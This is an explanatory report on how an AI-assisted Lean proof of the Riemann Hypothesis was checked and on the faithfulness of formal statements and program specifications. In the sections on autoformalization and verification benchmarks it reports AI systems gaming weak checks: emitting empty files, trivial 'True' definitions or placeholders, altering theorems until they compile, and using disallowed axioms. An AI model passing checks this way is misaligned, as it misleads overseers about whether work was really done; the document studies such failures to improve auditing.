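The log also contains results that look like failures. lean4lean stopped on five files because they exceeded its default limit on computing steps, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of data type in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. False rejects like these take up some of the auditor's time, but unlike false accepts, they are easy to notice and investigate.

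Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault that Trail of Bits exploited, so a successful build was weak evidence on its own. The nanoda and con-leche runs are stronger evidence because nanoda is written in Rust and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which is newer than the fix. Both read the exported data, so no code from the proof could run inside them.

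Claude had a part in almost every stage. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Despite this involvement, the result does not depend on Claude's judgment. People wrote nanoda and lean4lean, the consistency proof for con-leche is machine-checked, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the export and replay it.

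The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof and went through Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same export file. `comparator` and con-leche had both confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers, including con-ron and third-party programs, had accepted the export.

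The statement also lists the official kernel among the checkers of the export. Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the full export was still unfinished on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on ixbt.com. The communities may have relied on someone else's run. This matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted each file separately and the other checkers had accepted the whole export.

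The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. Sutherland's five theorems include a version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. This version doesn't cover wider classes of functions, though some reports call it the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name mathematicians also use for the hypothesis about those classes.

Xataka reports that Sutherland told *Scientific American* the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero". That seems fair for the formal proof, since an error would now have to get past four checkers, one of which has a proof of consistency, or be in the statement they all checked.

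### A statement that was there first

The statement was unusually safe because Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that added the zeta function and the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib. Their paper appeared in July 2025, sixteen months before the proof. In ordinary notation, the definition comes to

$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0,\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\; s \neq 1 \;\implies\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

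The definition uses the condition $s \neq 1$ to leave out the point 1, because the zeta function has no value there but a Lean function must have a value everywhere.

An author who writes both the statement and the proof can make the statement easier to prove, by accident or on purpose. A reviewer then has to search all the author's definitions for the change. Here, the reviewers needed only a short file that imports Mathlib but none of the 17 million lines. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the definition before there was any proof to defend or attack.

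Loeffler and Stoll had also used the definitions behind the statement to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, as part of the same project. A serious mistake in the underlying functions would probably have caused problems in that proof. According to Head Topics, Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

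Few open problems are in such a good position. Xena reports that just stating the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. For a problem like that, checking the statement may be harder for people than checking the proof is for machines.

### Certified, understood and recognised

In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that the proof was formally certified by early December, but no human fully understood it. He was enthusiastic about the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from an AI system. A checker's verdict settles whether the theorem holds, but it doesn't explain why or give mathematicians a method they can use on other problems.

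Alpöge doesn't claim to understand all of it either. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge looked for a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge said it "far outpaced me" near the end. He warned that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense" and referred doubters to the Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

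A confused explanation would count against an ordinary paper, but it doesn't affect whether the proof assistant accepts the proof. It does leave other mathematicians with most of the work of understanding the argument. The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation by 22 November.

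The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. On 22 November, its website still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge.

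In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expected that reaching rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It acknowledged that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the rules, but it stood by the slow pace of evaluation and the rules' principles of correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Even if a qualifying paper had appeared that day, the institute could not have considered the prize before December 2028.

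## Making sure the formal statement says what was asked

The kernel of a proof assistant checks a proof only against a formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the question asked in ordinary language, a valid proof of it still compiles, uses only the standard axioms and passes a replay in every independent checker, but it doesn't prove what was asked.

Let $N$ be the question in ordinary language, $S$ the formal statement and $A$ the axioms. Anyone who wants to rely on the result needs two things:

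$$A \vdash S \ \text{ ($S$ follows from the axioms)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S \text{ means the same as } N.$$

$S$ is faithful to $N$ if the two have the same meaning. No proof checker can establish faithfulness, because $N$ is not a formal object that it could compare with $S$. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the formal statement was already in Mathlib when Alpöge released his Lean code. In autoformalization, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, and may then prove its own translation before anyone has examined it.

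### One theorem in three versions

A standard theorem of analysis is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compare three Lean translations of this sentence. The faithful one is:

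```lean
theorem maximum {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

The hypotheses are that `K` is compact and nonempty and that `f` is continuous on `K`. The conclusion is that there is a point `x` in `K` where `f(x)` is at least as large as `f(y)` for every `y` in `K`. The `sorry` replaces the proof, because only the statement matters here. Each of the other two versions differs from this one by a small edit.

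| Version | Edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | None | True, and the intended theorem |
| Missing hypothesis | Delete `(hne : K.Nonempty)` | False, because the empty set is compact but contains no `x` |
| Reordered quantifiers | Change the conclusion to `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | True but trivial, because `x` can be `y` itself |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Nobody can prove the false version, so anyone who tries will probably notice the mistake. The trivial version is more dangerous because it has a one-line proof, `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩`, which uses neither compactness nor continuity. It allows a different point for each `y`, whereas the real theorem requires a single point that works for every `y`.

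The English sentence doesn't contain the word "nonempty" either, because mathematicians take it for granted. A word-for-word translation therefore gives the false version, and a faithful translator has to add a hypothesis. This means that faithfulness can't be tested by how closely a translation matches the wording. In a pilot study of 400 translations by one AI system, Mohammad and Sheikh found that four kinds of change, including missing hypotheses, reordered quantifiers and wrong types, accounted for 94% of the errors.

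### Familiar symbols with unfamiliar values

A reader can also misjudge a formal statement because a symbol has an unexpected meaning. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib and Lean's own library assign a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. For example, `2 - 3` is 0 in the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and division by zero returns 0.

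These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, but they change which statements are true. The equation `a - b + b = a` fails for natural numbers when `a` is 2 and `b` is 3, because `2 - 3` is 0 and the left side becomes 3. Conversely, $1/x = 0$ has no real solution in ordinary mathematics, but $x = 0$ solves it in Lean. A careful translator therefore adds conditions such as `b ≤ a` and `x ≠ 0`, or does the subtraction in the integers.

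Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, report an AI system's mistranslation of an algebra textbook exercise into Lean. The exercise is to show that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The usual proof multiplies a matrix in the set by its inverse. But Lean's Mathlib library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis of the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. One of two model judges and one of three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

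### Each new check let another failure through

In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) describes a system that translates theorems from research papers into Lean to find out whether they are new. Porto tried to catch bad translations by tightening the conditions that a Lean file had to meet. At first, the system counted a translation as successful if the file compiled. During development, five failures got through one after another.

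| What the model produced | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| An empty file, in all five cases of the first run | A file without content has no errors. |
| `def CongruentNumber := True` | Porto now required at least one definition or theorem, and this is a definition. |
| A correct definition of the same concept, but no theorem | Porto had told the model not to trivialise definitions, and it had obeyed. |
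| A supporting definition with `sorry` in place of its content | The definition had a proper name and type. |
| One direction of an "if and only if" theorem | Everything in the file was correct, but half of the theorem was missing. |

A better mechanical check could have caught some of these. In the mode that Porto used for research papers, every theorem had `sorry` as its proof, so finding `sorryAx` among a theorem's axioms would not have indicated a problem. Listing the supporting definition's axioms separately would have exposed the gap. But no check of the Lean file alone can catch the half-translated equivalence, because the missing direction isn't in the file.

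Porto then read the seven translations that had compiled in the main study and judged four of them faithful. One person's reading of seven cases can't establish an error rate. Porto had also chosen the translation model for its results on the same papers that all four faithful translations came from.

### How often a statement that compiles is unfaithful

Zhang and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale by having eight AI systems translate 227 statements (97 in algebra, 67 in analysis and 63 in topology) from four open university textbooks into Lean. Because the textbooks contain no formal versions to compare with, a translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each rated its agreement with the source 9 or 10 out of 10.

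For all eight systems, more statements compiled than the judges accepted, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The table shows some of these results, along with those for two newer models that the researchers added later.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
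| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt (GPT-5.2 as the only judge) | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt (GPT-5.2 as the only judge) | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Letting GPT-5.2 revise its work in response to Lean's error messages raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the judges from 9 to 76. The agent could satisfy the compiler by changing the theorem, so it was in effect optimising against a weak test. Among runs with error messages, 82.9% of those with one or two steps ended in an accepted statement, compared with 11.5% of those with 19 to 24. Harder statements also take more steps, so long repairs may not be the only cause of the lower acceptance rate.

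One of the agent's failures was on an exercise about when a function of a complex variable has a logarithm. According to the exercise, it has one exactly when it is never zero and it turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. In the agent's version, the second condition required only that, for every loop in the domain, *some* loop can shrink to a point. A loop that never leaves its starting point always qualifies, so this condition always holds. That makes the statement false, because the function $g(z) = z$ on the plane without zero satisfies both conditions but has no logarithm there.

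People checked the judges' verdicts on translations by the agent that had all three tools. One expert confirmed 67 of a sample of 70 accepted translations, and a majority of three reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections. If the sample is representative, about 138 of the 227 translations (61%) were faithful, and roughly three in ten of the 198 that compiled had the wrong meaning.

The newer models do much better without any tools, but the books are freely available online, so the statements may have been in the models' training data. Nobody reviewed the newer models' translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the true error rate among them is unknown.

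### When the source is ambiguous or wrong

A faithful translation can't be more specific than its source. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an exercise about a vector space $V$ from Sheldon Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*. The exercise doesn't specify whether the scalars, the numbers that multiply the vectors, are real or complex, but according to an earlier passage in the book, they may be either. A formal version in ProofNet, a widely used set of translated exercises, covered only complex scalars. Experts who later revised ProofNet judged this version unfaithful and replaced it with one that covers both.

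Someone who saw only the exercise could not have known whether it covered real vector spaces as well as complex ones. A complex-only version would also cause problems later, because a theorem about real vector spaces could not use it. A translator therefore needs the definitions and standing assumptions that come before a statement as well as the statement.

In Erdős problem 124, the fault was in the published question. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 in Lean on its own. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a forum for Lean users whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem would first have to confirm that the statement was right. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions and that Aristotle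 had solved the easier one.

The problem starts with several whole numbers $d_1 < d_2 < \dots < d_r$, all at least 3, for which

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \frac{1}{d_2-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1.$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac16 = 1$. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power used at most once. The easier version allows zeroth powers, so each base contributes a 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on.

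A known result called Brown's criterion settles this version. Suppose a list of whole numbers in ascending order starts with 1, and no number on it exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1. Then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries on the list. To apply the criterion, take any power $x > 1$ on the list, and for each base $d_i$ let $d_i^{m_i}$ be its first power that is at least $x$. The smaller powers of all the bases add up to

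$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{d_i^{m_i}-1}{d_i-1} \;\ge\; (x-1)\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{1}{d_i-1} \;\ge\; x-1,$$

so $x$ exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, as the criterion requires.

The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, leaves out the zeroth powers and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without the three 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts at 3 and every running total is lower by three, so the argument above no longer works. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion.

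The article also quotes Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who believed that the Lean statement was faithful to a stronger form of the conjecture on the website. That is compatible with Tao's account. The website reproduced a question that Erdős had published in two problem collections in 1997, and Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten it there. Comparing the Lean file with the website could not reveal such an error, because the two matched.

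The proof was very short, which was a warning sign. Buzzard pointed out that most interesting problems are unlikely to have such short solutions. Another participant, James Hanson, objected that no theorem rules out a three-page proof of a famous result. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement and its history, but it doesn't show that the statement is wrong.

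### Auditing a statement

These cases suggest that the auditor should start with tests that a computer can help with, so that the expert reads a statement that has already passed them.

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try to prove the negation | False statements, such as the maximum theorem without "nonempty" | True statements that are too weak |
| Test small cases | Errors at the edges, such as an empty set, a zero matrix or `2 - 3` | Errors that appear only in larger cases |
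| Derive known consequences | Trivial or weakened statements, such as the maximum theorem with reordered quantifiers | Statements that are too strong |
| Check every definition | Placeholders, default values and restrictions such as complex scalars only | Correct definitions combined in the wrong way |
| Obtain a second independent formalization | One translator's slips | A misreading that both translators share |
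| Have an expert read the result | Missing parts and questions that nobody meant to ask | Unfamiliar conventions in the library |

Proving the negation is often quick because one counterexample is enough. The auditor should also try to prove the statement itself with Lean's automatic commands. If one of them proves a supposedly deep theorem, the formal statement is probably trivial. Another test is to try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, because a theorem whose hypotheses can't all be satisfied is vacuously true.

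Testing small cases can catch errors that are hard to see in the code. Claude Opus 5.5 translated into Lean a statement that counts the different groups of a given size. Its version compared the groups using Lean's default multiplication for that set, so the count was always 1. There are two groups of size 4, so testing that size exposes the mistake.

One test is to derive a known consequence from the formal statement. The maximum theorem, for example, implies that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 never exceeds some fixed number. The faithful version gives this consequence in one step, while the version with reordered quantifiers doesn't help prove it. However, a statement that is too strong also passes this test, and a false one always passes because it implies everything.

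Any two theorems that follow from the same axioms imply each other, because one can prove either from the axioms without using the other. The auditor must therefore require the derivation to use the statement under test. Mohammad and Sheikh overlook this when they define a faithful translation as one that is provably equivalent to a correct one. By that definition, the trivial version of the maximum theorem is faithful, because it and the correct version are both theorems.

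Two formalizations may be equivalent even if a search fails to prove it. Zhang and colleagues used a method that tries to prove each statement from the other and checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. It confirmed that 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations were equivalent. For the other 70, the search ended without a result.

An expert is the only one on this list who can notice that the question itself is flawed, as Bloom did with problem 124. But experts can make mistakes with Lean's conventions. In one translation about infinite series, the hypothesis used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence, a stronger condition than the exercise assumed. Two of three human reviewers and both model judges accepted the translation, and only a later check in Lean revealed the difference. The expert should therefore see the results of the definition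 check.

In lean-eval, Lean's public leaderboard for formalization problems, people carefully review each new problem statement before it enters the benchmark, and the `comparator` tool verifies the solutions automatically.

### Automatic judges and their measured errors

Expert reading is slow. Four specialists spent about eight person-months annotating 460 translations for Feng and colleagues. Developers therefore use language models to compare statements with their sources, which means relying on graders again. Several studies have measured how often these models are wrong.

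| Judge | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro together (Zhang and colleagues) | 59 translations by Aristotle | Agreed with the human majority on 91.5% |
| LeanScorer, an earlier automatic judge | The same 59 translations | Agreed with the human majority on 76.3% |
| A language model asked directly (Mohammad and Sheikh) | Translations with deliberately planted errors | Caught 63.3% of unfaithful statements while rejecting 3% of faithful ones |
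| GPT-6 Astra, with the surrounding text (Feng and colleagues) | 460 annotated translations | Gave the right overall verdict 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items |

The pair of judges in the first row was more reliable when it accepted a translation than when it rejected one. People confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances, but only 4 of its 7 rejections of translations that compiled. The human labels are imperfect too. On 69 disputed translations, any two reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time.

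A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Let $e$ be the share of translations that are unfaithful, $m$ the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Then

$$\text{share of rejections that are real errors} = \frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

When $m$ and $f$ are both 10% and the translator is wrong 30% of the time, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If the translator is wrong 1% of the time, only 8% of the same judge's rejections are real errors, and the rest are correct translations.

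Zhang and colleagues seem to have found this with the two newest models. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations that had compiled. Claude Opus 5.5, which had access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and 32 to mistakes by GPT-5.2. The other 18 involved defective textbook statements, sometimes combined with a judging mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, but the same procedure had found 47 of 57 errors in translations that people had labelled. In one case, GPT-5.2 scored two essentially identical translations 10 and 2. If only the encoding differed, this is a presentation effect, and it occurred even though GPT-5.2 was reading formal code.

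A judge can also correctly call a translation "unfaithful" after finding only one of its defects. In the study by Feng and colleagues, a judge had to match each phrase of the source with the corresponding part of the Lean code and mark every defect. GPT-6 Astra found all the defects in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. A developer who repaired only what the model reported would usually leave other errors in place. Running the judge again is of limited help, since eight models, on average, missed nearly two thirds of the defects in all three attempts.

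Judges also tend to guess when the source is ambiguous. Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text for 85 statements whose faithfulness depended on it. GPT-6 Astra marked 28.2% of these cases as impossible to decide and gave a definite verdict in the rest. When given text that fixed the meaning, it judged both the faithful and the unfaithful reading correctly 96.9% of the time. So it could apply an interpretation but often failed to detect that it needed one. Supplying the earlier definitions is a practical but only partial remedy, because the models also missed about three quarters of the defects that involved this context.

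Mohammad and Sheikh automate part of the audit. A language model writes some consequences that should follow from the source and others that should not, and Lean tries for up to 30 seconds to prove or refute each one from the translation. One translation claimed that every continuous function on an interval is uniformly continuous, which is true only if the interval contains its endpoints. The method exposed the missing condition with a counterexample, the function $1/x$ between 0 and 1. At the same 3% rate of false rejects, it caught 89.6% of the planted errors, compared with 63.3% for a language model asked for a verdict. On 384 real translations, its agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the language model's verdicts and 0.81 between two experts.

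These results come from a workshop paper that tested its own method on its own benchmark, and its theoretical guarantees are weaker than its experimental results. Because any two theorems imply each other, the guarantees don't cover statements that are true but trivial. The paper also describes as undetectable by this method an error in which a translation replaced groups with monoids, similar structures whose elements need not have inverses. The original theorem is that a structure-preserving map between groups is one-to-one if only the identity goes to the identity. This is false for maps that start from a monoid. For example, a map can start from the whole numbers 0 and up, combined by addition, and end in the set {0, 1}, where combining two values means taking the larger. If it sends 0 to 0 and every positive number to 1, only 0 goes to 0, but 1 and 2 both go to 1. An attempt to prove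 the negation could have found this error.

Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using their score to decide which statements an expert should read first, not to replace the expert. The other judges can reasonably be used this way too, at least for textbook mathematics. Zhang and colleagues included no research-level statements, so their figures don't show how well a judge would do on something like the Hodge conjecture.

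## Proving programs correct instead of testing them

Proving a program correct, like proving a theorem, starts with a formal statement. For a single function, this is usually a contract with two parts. The precondition lists what the inputs must satisfy, and the postcondition describes how the result must relate to them. With $P$ for the precondition, $Q$ for the postcondition and $C$ for the program, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, write the claim as

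$$\forall x, y:\quad P(x) \text{ and } y = C(x) \implies Q(x, y).$$

Take `page_count`, the function that works out how many pages an online shop needs. Its precondition is that the number of products $n$ is at least 0 and the number per page $k$ is at least 1. Its postcondition is that $r$ pages have room for all the products and one page fewer would not:

$$rk \ge n \quad\text{and}\quad (r-1)k < n.$$

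The faulty patch `items // per_page + 1` returns three pages for 20 products at ten per page. That breaks the second condition, because two pages are enough, so no valid proof of the patch exists, whether or not anyone thinks to test 20 products. The postcondition also requires zero pages for an empty shop. The customer's report left that case open, so whoever writes the contract decides it, perhaps without noticing.

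### How a verifier handles a loop

Suppose a developer writes the function with a loop that adds pages until every product has a place:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    pages = 0
    covered = 0
    while covered < items:
        covered += per_page
        pages += 1
    return pages
```

The number of products has no upper limit, so a verifier can't follow the loop through every case. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first iteration and after each one. Here the invariant is that `covered` equals `pages * per_page` and is less than `items + per_page`. The verifier uses the contract and the invariant to generate four statements to prove.

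| Stage | Statement to prove | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | The invariant holds when `pages` and `covered` are 0. | `items` is at least 0 and `per_page` at least 1. |
| During a round | If the invariant holds and `covered < items`, it still holds after the round. | Both sides of the equation grow by `per_page`, and `covered` started below `items`. |
| After the last round | If the invariant holds and `covered >= items`, the postcondition holds. | `covered` is the number of pages times the number per page. |
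| Termination | `items - covered` gets smaller every round. | `per_page` is at least 1. |

The first two statements show by induction that the invariant holds after any number of rounds. The formula at the start of this section covers only calls that return a result, so the verifier also needs the last statement. The precondition excludes zero products per page because the loop would then never end.

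Finding the invariant is often the hard part. If the developer leaves out the condition that `covered` is less than `items + per_page`, the rest of the invariant is still true, but the postcondition no longer follows from it. The verifier then rejects a correct program. A failed proof can therefore mean a faulty program, a weak invariant or a proof search that stopped too soon.

Dafny, a programming language built for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, pass these statements to a solver that searches for proofs automatically, while the user mainly supplies hints such as invariants. The solvers handle only limited kinds of statement and are hard to debug when they fail, as Ye, Yan and colleagues point out in *VERINA* (2025). In Lean, a person or an AI system can write out the intermediate steps, and the kernel checks the finished proof.

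### What a sorting specification leaves open

For a function that sorts a list of numbers, an obvious postcondition is that the output is sorted, meaning no number is larger than the next. An empty list counts as sorted, so a program that always returns one satisfies this specification, and the proof is trivial. Some fixes to the specification still allow incorrect programs.

| Postcondition | A program that satisfies it |
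|---|---|
| The output is sorted. | One that always returns `[]` |
| The output is sorted and as long as the input. | One that returns the right number of zeros |
| The output is sorted and contains the same values as the input. | One that drops repeats and returns `[1, 2]` for `[2, 1, 2]` |
| The output is sorted and is a rearrangement of the input. | Only one that returns the right list |

A rearrangement contains each value exactly as often as the input does. Only one list is both sorted and a rearrangement of the given numbers, so the last postcondition determines the result.

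The specification doesn't restrict how the program sorts the list. A program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one satisfies it, but 20 different numbers have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. The specification also leaves out memory use and whether the function may change the original list. If the program sorts customer records by city, the specification allows any order among customers in the same city.

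AI agents do use such freedom. In Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), *Vero*, agents that had to write both code and proofs sometimes avoided an algorithm that was hard to verify by writing a simpler one that met the same specification. The proof would still go through even if the simpler program were slower.

Preconditions can fail in a less visible way. To demonstrate this, Nair and colleagues wrote a contract whose postcondition accepted every right result and rejected every wrong one in their tests, but whose precondition accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle. If $P(x)$ is false for every $x$, the formula at the start of this section is true for any program. Because they wrote the contract themselves, it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

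### Models that write the specification, the code and the proof

Several benchmarks ask a model for some or all of these three parts. They differ in how they decide whether a specification is right.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How it judges a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Verina (2025) | 189 in Lean | It tries to prove that the specification agrees with a reference, and otherwise tests it on right and wrong examples. |
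| CLEVER (2025) | 161 in Lean, adapted from HumanEval | It requires a proof that the specification is equivalent to a hidden reference. |
| Vericoding (2025) | 12,504 in Dafny, Verus and Lean | It supplies the specification, so there is nothing to judge. |
| VeriContest (2026) | 946 in Rust, with Verus specifications | It mainly runs the specification on correct cases and on altered ones that it must reject. |

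One Verina task is to remove the element at a given position from an array. The postcondition requires that the result is one element shorter, everything before the position is unchanged, and everything after it has moved one place earlier. For `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` and position 2 (counting from zero), the right result is `[1, 2, 4, 5]`. The wrong examples `[1, 2, 4]`, `[2, 2, 4, 5]` and `[1, 2, 4, 4]` each break one of the three requirements, so a specification that omits a requirement will probably accept one of them.

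The early results were poor, especially for proofs. OpenAI's o3 proved 4.9% of the Verina tasks in one attempt. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the best method it tried fully verified one problem of 161. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) evaluated nine models, which together solved 12.9% of its Lean tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers and 25.4% of the tasks it had taken from Verina, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

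Newer models do much better, though no single study covers every task and benchmark. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.5 on Verina's code and specification tasks, while *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports the result of Harmonic's system on the proof task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tests three AI agents on CLEVER. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the original VeriContest scores and its own.

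| Benchmark and system | Specification | Code | Proof | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, o3 (2025) | 52.3% | 72.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Verina, GPT-5.5 | 68.8% | 96.8% | – | – |
| Verina with larger test suites, GPT-5.5 | 44.4% | 86.2% | – | – |
| Verina, Aristotle | – | – | 84.7% | – |
| CLEVER, best results of 2025 | 1.9% | – | 8.7% (code and proof) | 0.6% |
| CLEVER, best results of 2026 | 41.6% | – | 65.2% (code and proof) | 36.6% |
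| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 92.2% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| VeriContest, Claude Opus 5.5 with Rust-Prover | – | – | 100% | – |

Harmonic's headline figure of 96.8% counts both 160 proofs and 23 disproofs, in which Aristotle found a counterexample. A disproof is useful because it reveals a mismatch between program and specification, but it doesn't verify the program, so the table gives only the share proved. Logical Intelligence, a competing company, claims 100% on Verina in *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art*.

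Bai and colleagues built the larger Verina test suites by having a model write wrong programs designed to satisfy weak specifications, then keeping the wrong results that those specifications accepted. On the new tests, GPT-5.5's specification score fell by about a third, far more than its code score did.

### Proofs have become cheap for short programs

Proof rates on VeriContest have changed quickly. GPT-5.5 proved 14.0% of the problems in Verus with one attempt at each. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Rust-Prover, translated 1,007 VeriContest programs and their specifications into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

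One of the programs reverses the digits of a whole number and returns 0 if the result is too large for 32 bits. The model had to find an invariant for the program's loop. It chose the invariant that the two numbers in the loop stay non-negative and that finishing the reversal from their current values gives the expected answer. It completed the proof in about two minutes, in about 150 lines of Lean. The benchmark's own proof uses nearly the same invariant, which the model had not seen.

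The two VeriContest proof scores are not directly comparable. Opus 5.5 had up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem, although 71% of its proofs passed the first check. It also proved restated versions of the specifications. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restatements. For most of the others, the researchers relied on reviews by an AI agent, some of which covered only samples. Switching to Lean doesn't account for all of the improvement. When Serbanuta and colleagues ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

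Whole software projects are harder. Vero contains 43 of them, with 2,705 specifications that people reviewed. The agent has to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were too hard for every agent. Agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of building lemmas they could reuse across the project.

The proofs behind a high score also need to be checked for disallowed axioms, like any Lean proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports a system that solved all 100 of its software verification tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 solutions remained after the researchers excluded those that used disallowed axioms.

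### A proof rarely exposes a weak specification

The CLEVER scores understate what the 2026 models can do, because many of the reference specifications are wrong. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the reference specification used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification for square roots might require that the input is not negative *and* that the result is its root. No program can satisfy this, because a program doesn't control its input.

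Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that it judged to be reasonable readings for 159 of the 161 problems, and the researchers inspected its judgments. It proved only 67 equivalent to the references. For 13 problems, the reference was sound but the description was ambiguous, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reading the authors had chosen. The equivalence test can also pass bad specifications, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

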